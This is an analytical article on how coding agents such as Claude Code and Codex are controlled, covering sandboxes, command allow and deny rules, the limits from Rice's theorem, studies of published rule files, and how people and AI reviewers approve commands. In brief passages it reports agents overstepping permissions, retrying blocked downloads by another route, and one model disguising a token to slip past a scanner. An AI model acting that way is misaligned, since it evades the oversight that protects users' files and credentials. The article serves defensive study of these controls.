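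A policy engine can request approval less often when commands run in a sandbox. Codex works freely inside the sandbox boundary and requests approval to cross it. A reviewer model can decide on these requests instead of a person, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* specifies that this changes only who decides and doesn't enlarge the sandbox. Claude Code can likewise run most sandboxed commands without asking. But the agent can still damage anything inside the boundary. The project directory has to be writable for the agent to do its work, so a sandbox doesn't protect a developer's unsaved changes there, though a deny rule or a reviewer might.

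Network limits are also coarse. Claude Code's proxy normally checks the destination's name but not the contents of encrypted traffic. If a developer allows GitHub so that the agent can fetch code, data could also leave by that route.

Narrow credentials can limit what an agent does once it reaches a service by that route. If a token permits only reading, the service should refuse an attempt to publish, however the agent phrases the command. A download-only credential might have kept OpenAI's agents from leaving their first notes in the package repository. A short lifetime also helps, because a token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day, although an agent can still misuse it during that hour.

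Anthropic's sandbox can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, and Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to protect. Users can list the credentials they want protected and either block access to them or mask them. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to approved destinations. An agent that copied the placeholder to a public page would not reveal the credential. It could still use the real credential for anything the approved service permits, so masking works best with a token that has few permissions.

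In auto mode with the sandbox on, Claude lists the network destinations a command needs, and the reviewer judges them together with the command. If the reviewer approves a destination that isn't already on the allowlist, it stays open only while that command runs.

### Installing a package

These controls differ greatly in how they handle a request such as "install this package." The agent responds to the request by proposing the install command of a package manager, a program that downloads software components and adds them to a project.

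If an allow rule for a package manager's install command ends in a wildcard, the command runs immediately for any package, because the rule doesn't compare the package name with the user's request. The user could write a rule for one package alone, but that package may depend on dozens of others that the command doesn't mention. Some packages also include set-up scripts, which the package manager may run during installation. Without a sandbox, those scripts have the same access to the computer as the user.

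In a sandbox, the command starts but can't download anything until the user or the reviewer approves the package manager's server. The command can then add the package to the project. A set-up script can't change the user's other files or contact an unapproved server, but it can still alter the project's code and read credentials that the user hasn't protected. The sandbox also blocks some legitimate installations, such as those that make a program available across the whole computer.

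Neither control would detect that the agent had picked the wrong package. A reviewer is more likely to catch the mistake because it can read the request. By default, Anthropic's reviewer allows packages already listed in the project's files. It blocks an installation from a public source if the company has its own internal source and the reviewer has information about it.

Sophos recorded Codex's attempts to download the Python installer, which the security rules blocked because of the tools Codex used. A network allowlist would have permitted the download with either tool if it included Python's official site, and blocked it with both if it didn't.

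### Interruptions, set-up work and broken tools

Precise text rules take time to write. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a developer describes building templates with more than 80 patterns for Claude Code and spending a week adjusting colons, spaces and wildcards. When the permission prompts continued, the developer replaced the patterns with one broad permission. According to a later note in the post, Claude Code can also prompt because a command changes directory, so the patterns may not have been at fault. This is one person's experience, but the number of users with interpreter rules suggests that many others have accepted less precise rules to reduce interruptions.

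Rules that are too strict stop work when nobody is there to approve commands. Claude Code has a mode for automated jobs that refuses anything that would otherwise need approval, so someone has to predict every command the job will need. Prempti's monitoring mode can help with this by recording what the rules would have done without blocking anything. CNCF recommends running it for a few sessions before enforcing the rules.

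A sandbox requires less knowledge of individual commands but more setup on the computer. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox requires two additional programs, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to their security settings. If a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation that depends on the sandbox has to change this default so that Claude Code refuses to start instead.

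Some tools stop working in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs software in containers, is incompatible with it. Most database programs can't connect to a server, even one on the allowlist, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy. On a Mac, git can't reach a repository over SSH, a common method of secure login.

Users can fix some of these failures by giving the sandboxed command access to one more directory or server. For the rest, they can exempt a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Claude Code may also offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing allow rule for the command counts as approval, so a broad rule written to avoid interruptions can also weaken the sandbox. Administrators can turn off these retries, but a developer whose database command fails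 must then run it personally or ask for an exemption.

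## Whether a rule about command text can separate benign from harmful use

A text rule works when dangerous commands look different from safe ones. They often do, but a rule can't rely on this, because a command's text doesn't fully determine what it will do, and knowing what it will do doesn't show whether the user authorised it. Steps that the user would allow one at a time can also end in something the user would have refused.

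### From text to effect

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns yes or no:

*r* : *C* × *Aⁿ* → {yes, no}

*C* is the set of commands available on the computer, *A* is the set of possible argument strings, and *n* is the number of arguments. If a deny rule's answer is yes, the policy engine blocks the command. An allow rule has the same form, except that yes lets the command run.

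They define an operation as a change in the state of some part of the computer, such as its file system:

*o* : *S* → *S*

*S* is the set of possible system states. A command performs the operation *o* if running it changes the state *s* into *o*(*s*). Two commands that work differently therefore perform the same operation if they leave the system in the same state.

The rule's inputs are the command and its arguments, but the command's effect also depends on the state of the system. If an agent proposes to delete a folder called "output", the rule returns the same decision whether the folder holds files that the project can regenerate in a minute or the only copy of a year's measurements. A policy engine can look up some of the missing facts, as Prempti does with the working directory, but someone has to decide in advance which facts matter.

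Chen and Lin's study covers seven kinds of file operation, including reading, writing, copying and deleting. It leaves out running code, because execution has no single effect an observer could check for. A rule about an interpreter therefore doesn't correspond to any single operation.

### Rice's theorem

One improvement is to read the script before running it. When the agent has written a script during the session, Anthropic's reviewer checks the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. But Rice's theorem limits how well any such check can work.

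The theorem is about what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as "never deletes a file", and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that runs any chosen calculation and deletes a file only if the calculation finishes. Checking that program would show whether the calculation ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

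*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists. That claim is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program is easy to understand, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

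*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, gives two conditions for applying the theorem. The agent's programs must be written in a language that can express any computation, and the rule must be about what the programs do. Both conditions hold when an agent writes Python and the rule forbids its scripts from deleting anything outside the project.

### What a cautious rule can do

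Although Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, a checker can still refuse whatever it can't judge. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet its obligations if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list can leave out other safe programs. Linux already has such a gatekeeper for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the core of the operating system. It admits only those it can prove safe, so it refuses some harmless ones.

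A cautious rule can reject many safe systems. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule on millions of very simple simulated systems, admitting a system only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. The rule never admitted an unsafe system, but the share of safe ones it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the systems grew from three internal states to five.

A rule can allow many everyday commands without predicting the behaviour of an arbitrary program. A command that lists the files in a folder, for example, does one narrow thing. Anthropic's fixed allowlist consists of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. These tools can still cause harm, because a file may contain a password, but their effects are predictable.

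Hard cases also seem rare among programs not designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions. Among those whose behaviour the simulation could determine, only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action, and running each program for 128 steps was enough to catch all of them. Random toy programs differ too much from agents' scripts for these percentages to apply to both. Still, the result suggests that the theorem matters most when someone writes a program to defeat the checker. An overeager agent usually has no reason to do that, although OpenAI's long-running model did disguise a login token to get it past a scanner.

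If a script may run for at most an hour, a checker can in principle find out what it does by running it for that hour. But Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as the program itself. In the worst case, then, reading the code in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox, which avoids the need for prediction by blocking forbidden actions as they happen.

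### From effect to authorisation

Even software that could predict every effect of a command would still need information about what the user had allowed. Anthropic's reviewer checks whether a push would go to a public repository, but that alone doesn't show whether the push is harmful. The maintainer of an open-source library wants the code to be public, but pushing a company's private code to the same place would leak it.

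Benign and harmful uses sometimes share both the same command and the same result. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) compares two deletions of the same file. The agent should carry out the first because the request is legitimate, but its software should block the second because an instruction planted in an untrusted document triggered it.

A rule written in advance can't handle such differences if the agent does many kinds of work. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the example of an agent that can send money. A transfer is appropriate if the user asked the agent to refund someone, but it is theft if the user asked only for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule has to permit transfers in both cases or in neither.

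In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) proposed writing a new policy for each request instead. A language model would turn the user's request into rules for that task, and ordinary software would enforce them. The rules would ban transfers for the inbox summary but not for the refund.

This brings authorisation into the rules, but only as far as the user has expressed it. Sapien, a policy engine from Google that follows this approach, gives the agent wide permissions for a request as vague as "handle my inbox". If the user names the wrong file to delete, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion.

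Anthropic's experience suggests that authorisation is harder to judge than danger. The company examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had wrongly allowed. In most of them, the reviewer had correctly recognised the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier pull request but hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history, and the reviewer can misjudge this even after reading the request.

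### From one step to a sequence

A user may not object to an agent reading a confidential report or posting on a public forum, but few would approve of it posting the report there. Because acceptable actions can combine into an unacceptable one, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session.

Software can enforce some rules about sequences of actions by keeping a record of what the agent has done. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies which policies can be guaranteed by checking each action before it runs. Software can enforce a daily limit on payments to any one recipient, because it can add up the earlier payments. It can also enforce a rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws access. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a message contains personal data, and that judgment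 will sometimes be wrong.

Such a check can't enforce some policies at all. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the software can't determine whether the confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, it can't take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop an agent that would have complied.

Sapien applies the same idea to whole tasks. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first. The agent may then pay only Acme, and only an amount that appears in the list. A list of allowed tools can't express this rule, because the permitted payment depends on what the agent has already found out.

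Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with such lists, also written afresh for each task. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and checked whether any sequence of actions the policy allowed could reach the attacker's goal. On short tasks, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, depending on the model, while the lists ruled out 83% to 87%. On 108 longer tasks, where the attacker could misuse tools that the task itself needed, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the lists ruled out 32%. Agents with Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents with no policy, but the longer tasks took them an average of 679 seconds instead of 548.

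These results are for hijacked agents, so they don't show how many overeager actions such a policy would prevent. They also depend on narrow tools. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, and a rule can check both. Before the longer tasks, the researchers removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python and required the policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could run. They write that rules about a tool's arguments can't check whether Python code matches the user's intent. Rules about sequences therefore work best where the text of a command already makes its effect fairly clear.

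### Four policies for one script

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a folder of sales records. The agent writes a Python script and asks to run it. The script may do what the user wanted. It may instead contain a mistake that overwrites the records, or it may upload them to an outside charting service because the agent thought a chart would help. The command that starts the script can be the same in all three cases.

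| Policy | Useful work it stops | Harm it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow Python | None | Anything the user's account can do |
| Always refuse Python | Every script, including harmless ones | None from Python, though the agent may turn to another tool |
| Allow Python for this file name | Scripts with any other name | Anything the file does when it runs |
| Allow Python in a sandbox | Scripts that need blocked files or servers | Damage inside the project, and misuse of any access the sandbox permits |

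A rule that always allows Python lets all three versions of the script run. A rule that always refuses it blocks all three, so the user has to run the script personally or go without the summary. Refusal can still look effective, because a guarantee of missing few violations doesn't account for the useful work blocked. Ray notes that software can meet such a guarantee by blocking everything.

A rule that allows a script by file name doesn't restrict what the script contains. The user may have approved a version that only read the records. If the agent later edits the script to correct an error, the rule also allows the new version, even if it overwrites the records. A policy engine could tie the approval to the file's exact contents, but every correction would then need a new approval, and the script might still load other files that had changed since.

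The sandbox is the only one of the four that can distinguish the upload from the other two versions without anyone reading the script. It blocks the upload unless the charting service is on its list of permitted destinations. It doesn't prevent the overwriting, because the project folder has to be writable. The user can recover the records if the project's version history includes them. Anthropic relies on that history when it lets its agent edit project files without review, but it doesn't include work that nobody has saved to it. Making the records read-only in the sandbox would prevent the damage, but the user would have to think of it beforehand.

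The sandbox also does not determine what the user authorised. If the user had asked for a chart from that service, the sandbox would block a legitimate upload until someone changed its settings. It would also let the script replace an earlier summary that the user had said to leave untouched. Limiting effects makes mistakes about authorisation less harmful, but a person or a reviewer model still has to judge what was authorised.

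### False alarms in the search for human intruders

Researchers faced the same ambiguity when they tried to detect human intruders from the text of their commands. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained separate models for 16 Windows tools, including certutil. The models that had enough harmless examples for a test were right about 99.4% of the time on average. In a second test, the models recognised all 83 malicious commands, although some of these came from the training data, while Microsoft's Defender caught eight.

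Stamp then ran the models on live commands from many computers and got far more false alarms than expected, because attacks are so rare. If one command in 10,000 is malicious, and a detector flags every malicious command and 1% of the harmless ones, only about one alert in 100 is real. Stamp recommends against sending such results straight to analysts as alerts, and doubts that software can take over the task completely.

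High accuracy can also hide missed attacks. In *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), two standard models scored above 98% accuracy on ordinary data, in which harmless commands outnumbered malicious ones by 15 to 1. A detector that labelled every command harmless would score about 94% on that data. *SENTINEL* then tested the same models on 50 commands from a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure and 50 harmless commands that used the same utilities. The models caught only 50% and 58% of the malicious commands.

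The researchers' own system caught 94% but also flagged 10% of the harmless commands. It looks at up to five commands from the same hour, because steps that are routine individually, such as identifying the current user and listing accounts, can together prepare for password theft. Removing this feature lowered accuracy on the 100 commands by two points, or about two commands, too few to show how much sequences help. An earlier study, *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (2021), considered only a command and the program that started it, because storing and analysing sequences would have taken more resources.

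Many false alarms come from work an organisation has approved. *On fair and realistic performance evaluations for graph-based lateral movement detectors* (2026) attributes some of them to administrators who manage machines remotely, since intruders use the same software to move through a network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) builds simulated company records for testing detectors and includes harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups, developers' new programs and engineers' emergency work.

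The figures don't transfer directly to agents. Intruders often disguise their commands, and the part of Shoeb and colleagues' system that helped most detects signs of disguise. An overeager agent's command usually contains no such signs, so its text may provide even less evidence of harmful use.

A policy engine for agents has an advantage over these detectors because it has access to the user's request. Ray proves that, for any given amount of information, no rule can reduce false blocks below a certain rate at each rate of missed violations, assuming that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Additional information, such as the user's request, can lower that limit. For an intrusion detector, getting more information might mean finding the administrator and asking what they were doing.

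## What studies of real rule files found

Many developers publish their agent's permission rules along with their code, so researchers can study them. Chen and Lin collected denylists from GitHub and tested how well they block the actions the developers seem to want to prevent. Others have counted allow rules, and Anthropic has released figures on its own users' settings. Most denylists omit at least one command that can do what they are meant to prevent, and many allow rules permit almost anything.

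### Gaps in the denylists

Chen and Lin found 24,453 projects with a denylist for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex, where the feature was new. To save time, they used a random 1,000 of the Claude Code projects. The final sample had 1,709 lists containing 13,332 rules, or about eight rules per list.

One project's list has six rules that each stop a common program from displaying files that usually hold passwords and other private settings. The author evidently wanted to keep the agent from reading those files, but the list omits other programs on an ordinary Linux computer that can also display them.

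If a list blocked at least one command that performs an operation, such as deleting a file, Chen and Lin assumed without asking that its author wanted to block that operation. They then looked for other commands on a test computer that could perform it, and ran each one in a sandbox to confirm that it worked. They counted a list as incomplete if it failed to block even one of the confirmed commands.

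They did this for seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing a file's permissions or owner. Of the lists that blocked some form of an operation, 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete, depending on the operation. More lists covered deletion than any other operation.

This is a strict test, because a list with one obscure gap fails just as one with 200 gaps does. It suits the threat Chen and Lin had in mind, an attacker who controls the agent and has read the list. An overeager agent usually writes a command in its most common form, which a short list may well stop. Anthropic similarly says in its documentation that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary". But an agent may try something else after a refusal, as Codex did when a security rule blocked its download. Chen and Lin didn't run any agents, so their percentages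 don't show how often an agent would find a gap.

The percentages could also be too low or too high. The search probably missed some gaps, which would make the true figures higher. Guessing what rule writers intended could make the reported figures too high. For example, someone might block a download program to keep the agent off the internet, but because that program can also write files, the study could count their blocklist as a failed attempt to prevent writing.

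The test computer ran Debian, a version of Linux, with its standard programs. A Mac comes with a different set, and a denylist probably has more gaps on a computer where a developer has installed more software. The study also leaves out network access, so it can't show how well denylists prevent an agent from sending data elsewhere.

Most of the lists came from little-known projects. Of the 1,709 projects, 1,629 had fewer than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show interest, and only 11 had at least 1,000. These 11 had the lowest share of incomplete lists for four of the seven operations, but in a group this small, one list changes the share by at least nine percentage points. The share was above 44% at every level of popularity and above 46% for each of the three agents.

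Professional maintenance doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Chen and Lin found a gap in Anthropic's list of the interpreter rules that auto mode suspends, and reported it to the company.

### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for the gaps. One is that rule writers don't know the less common commands. To test this, they ranked commands by popularity using the Debian Popularity Contest, a survey of the software on volunteers' computers. Rarer commands were more likely to be gaps, especially among commands that read, write or create files.

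For deletion, a command's popularity made almost no difference, so unfamiliarity with rare commands explains little of the gaps in protection against deletion, which is the protection authors most often want. Popularity is also an indirect measure of what authors know, because an author might know a rare command and leave it out because the agent is unlikely to use it.

Authors may also leave multi-purpose commands off their lists because they need them. An author might need a program to read files, and blocking it to prevent overwriting would also prevent reading. Chen and Lin compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The median multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for the median single-purpose command.

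The medians make the difference look larger than it is. If we pick one command at random from each group, the multi-purpose one gets past more lists about 65% of the time, which statisticians would call a small effect. The bottom quarter of each group got past about 280 lists or fewer, so the groups differ mainly in the commands that get past the most lists.

The comparison doesn't show that authors left these commands out on purpose. A command that performs four operations can expose a gap in any list that covers at least one of them, so it has more chances to do so than a single-purpose command. Multi-purpose commands would therefore get past more lists even if authors chose what to block at random. Deliberate omission is still plausible, but interviews with authors would be better evidence for it.

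Chen and Lin rejected the third explanation, that authors miss commands whose abilities are hidden behind some other apparent purpose. They identified each command's obvious abilities from its tldr page, a short community-written guide to the command's most common uses. Across all the operations, 40.1% of commands whose guide mentioned the operation were gaps, compared with 5.7% of the rest. If hidden abilities were the main cause, the second figure should have been higher than the first.

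Chen and Lin conclude that most of the missed commands are documented "in plain sight", but they report the rate of gaps in each group without the group sizes. For reading, the rate was 45.0% among commands whose guide mentions the operation and 15.3% among the rest. The second rate was bound to be low, because many of those commands can't perform the operation at all. The second group may also be much larger, and if it has more than three times as many commands as the first, it contains more of the gaps. The result shows that many gaps involve well-documented abilities, but hidden abilities could still account for a lot of them.

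### The cost of a complete list

A rule file's author could try to close the gaps by adding every missing command. Chen and Lin counted how many commands an incomplete list would need for each operation on their test computer.

| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Creating a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Writing to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
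| Deleting a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing the owner or group | 11 | 7–12 |
| Changing permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

The figure of 217 is for reading alone. To close the gaps in every operation it already covers, a list would need 180 more commands on average and 603 at most. This average is below 217 because many lists don't try to block reading at all. It is unclear how these counts relate to the comparison of multi-purpose and single-purpose commands, which covers only 144 commands.

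A careful author could complete the list for file permissions in a few minutes. Length is a problem for the reading list, but a bigger one is that many of the missing programs have other uses, so blocking them all would stop harmless tasks. The author would also have to update the list whenever someone installed new software.

### Allow rules that permit almost anything

Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands. Its figures for rules that allow every shell command (5%) and for interpreter rules (43%) come from the same data.

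Anthropic doesn't specify what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, about 97% of the people who had written an allow rule had at least one very broad one. If they are shares of the people with a rule, only about 24% of active users had a rule this broad.

The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Users avoided questions in other ways too. At some point, 62% had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

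Anthropic doesn't explain how it collected these figures or how many users they cover. It published them when it made auto mode the default for many customers, and evidence of careless settings supports that change. The figures predate the change, so fewer of these broad rules may now be in effect.

An analysis by the security firm UpGuard (2026) provides a partial check from outside the company. In January, UpGuard published its study of 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had put on GitHub. It found that 14.5% of the files allowed the agent to run any Python program, 14.4% allowed any JavaScript program through Node.js, and 2.6% allowed the agent to start a new shell. Fewer than a third of the files contained any of these rules, even assuming no overlap.

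That is lower than 48% of users, but the two figures may be compatible. Each of UpGuard's files covers one project. Anthropic would count a developer with a broad rule in one of ten projects as a user with such a rule, but the other nine files would have no broad rule. Anthropic's figures are also about five months newer, and broad rules may have spread in that time.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer broad rules. The researchers, mostly at the software company Red Hat, examined 2,660 public agent setups and found a broad permission to run code in 67 of them, or 2.5%. Many of the setups had no file where such a rule could appear, and among the 533 with settings files or hooks, the share was 12.6%. The researchers searched mainly for setups that people advertise or distribute, and people may take more care over these than over their private settings.

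Counts like these also depend on researchers interpreting the rules as the agent does. UpGuard warned that 29.0% of its files allowed `find`, a file-search program that can also start other programs. Like UpGuard, Kapner and colleagues first assumed that a general rule allowing `find` would let it start other programs without the user's approval. They then learned from Anthropic's documentation that Claude Code still asks in that case, and removed 62 findings from their results. Their second program for checking the results had made the same mistake. UpGuard's warning is therefore probably exaggerated, unless Claude Code behaved differently in January.

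UpGuard's simpler counts don't have this problem. The company found that 22.2% of the files let the agent use the standard delete command on any target without asking, and 19.7% let it push code to a shared repository. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule, though the true figure for projects may be higher because teams can keep deny rules in a separate, shared settings file. Still, Chen and Lin studied only projects with a denylist, whose developers may be more cautious than most.

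### Why both lists fail

Denylists tend to be too narrow and allowlists too broad, partly because the tools are useful. A developer who works in Python can hardly deny it, and leaving it off both lists means frequent permission prompts, so allowing it is easiest. Anthropic says many users write such rules for convenience.

The two weaknesses can also combine. A developer might block the delete command but allow Python, which can delete the same files. None of these studies counted how many people have both kinds of rule, so we don't know how common this is.

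The design of the permission prompt probably also contributes to the imbalance between allow and deny rules. When a user opts out of further questions, Claude Code often saves an allow rule that covers more than the command on the screen. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, approving one run of a project's tests can save a rule allowing the test command with any arguments. According to UpGuard, such suggestions can extend to any Python script. The prompt in Anthropic's example has no option to save a deny rule, so a user who wants one has to write it separately. Some of the imbalance may therefore reflect the software's suggestions rather than what users would have chosen.

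### Rules that don't fit a command pattern

Some things developers want to forbid can't go on a denylist. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) studied rules that developers write in ordinary sentences in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model. Yan collected 481 of these files from GitHub, and a language model identified 870 security rules in them. Yan then asked whether Claude Code had a built-in control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting, that could enforce each rule without extra programming.

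Few of the security rules had a matching control. Two security practitioners checked a sample of 180 passages, and the estimated share was 4.4% under the strictest standard and up to about 16% under looser ones. The difference depends mainly on whether to count controls that can block the right command but can't express the whole rule.

For example, a developer might write that the agent may publish a package only during a release. A deny rule can block the publishing command, but it would block it during releases too. Another common instruction is never to commit secrets, such as passwords or keys, to the project's history. Claude Code's permission rules can match the commit command, but they don't check whether the commit contains secrets.

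These results suggest another reason why denylists are short, one that Chen and Lin didn't test. Someone who knows every relevant command may still be unable to write the rule they want, because it depends on a condition, a file's contents or someone's approval. The wording of an instruction gives little indication of whether a control exists to enforce it. Yan points out that developers get no feedback about this either, so they may believe the software enforces a sentence that only the model will read.

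The estimate comes from a search that caught only about two thirds of the security rules in a separate check of 50 complete files. Some teams may enforce their instructions with scripts or checks that Yan didn't examine, so a rule without a built-in control isn't necessarily unprotected. The model may also follow a rule that nothing enforces.

People may also prefer not to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to set rules for a simulated assistant. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule covered every tool with the same consequence, so participants didn't have to list commands. They still chose "ask" for 114 of the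 140 rules, which left the decision until the assistant was about to act.

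## How well people and AI reviewers judge commands

When no rule allows or blocks a command, a person or a reviewer model has to decide whether it may run. In the one large comparison so far, which Anthropic ran on its own product, people let through most plainly dangerous commands, while the reviewer model stopped most of them. Reviewer models do much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may act on.

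### Approval rates and fatigue

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. The company takes the August figure as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, noting that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests.

The approval rate alone can't prove this, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer model for Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate. A plan also gives a user more to disagree with than a single command does. A better test is whether people refuse the few requests they should.

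*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or connected services and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

General carelessness doesn't explain well why developers approve agents' actions without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The habit was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among the rest (43%). The sample wasn't representative, and developers were describing their own behavior, perhaps inaccurately.

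Even an attentive user may not learn much from a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some had both problems). Permission requests usually show the command but not its effect on the user's files. The study covers only reports of damage, so it doesn't measure how often requests helped users prevent it.

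Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about such decisions. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. If Claude Code saves a tired user's approval as an allow rule, the rule stays in force after the session ends.

### The study with 1,053 testers

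Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

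The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The reviewer model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the model had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number blocked from 937 to just 943, leaving 110 unblocked.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had handled 50 or more requests. The AI reviewer's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The testers' decline is consistent with fatigue, but those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

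The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if they approved the wrong command, so a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The study measured only responses to dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These limits probably don't reverse such a wide gap for people who click through requests, but the study provides little evidence about developers who read every command.

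People did better in Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, and participants who had to decide on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. They had only 18 decisions to make, and the requests described each action in plain language. Refusing also remained a normal part of the job, since more than a third of the requests went beyond the tasks.

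The actions were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Another group in Yan's experiment had help from a reviewer model, which allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The ten included all seven that went too far, but participants blocked those only 53.9% of the time. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant who accepted an offer of travel insurance, for example, may have wanted it even though it wasn't part of the task.

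### How Claude Code's reviewer works

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan. For each action that reaches it, auto mode's AI reviewer gets the user's messages and a record of the agent's actions, including the proposed one. The software removes the agent's own messages and tool output.

Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the reviewer's input because the agent might, for example, wrongly state that the user had approved a deletion. The reviewer did worse on a set of overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool output. It missed fewer of these actions when it received only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

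Leaving out the tool output makes some commands harder to judge. For example, if an agent proposes to cancel a job by a number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on code or services the agent has no reason to trust, and skipping checks on shared systems. The reviewer compares the action with this list, then with a short list of exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it. By default, it trusts only the repository the user is working in, but a company can add its own servers and services.

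The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without written reasoning, under instructions to block if in doubt. The action runs unless the model objects, in which case the second stage gives it the same material and asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, so only the rest need the slower, more expensive reasoning.

### Error rates and misread consent

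Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' real use of Claude Code and on 52 real overeager actions.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also clears some actions that the first stage had rightly flagged. The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52, and with so few cases the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. These results are for the version Anthropic described in March. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the repository and where data is going.

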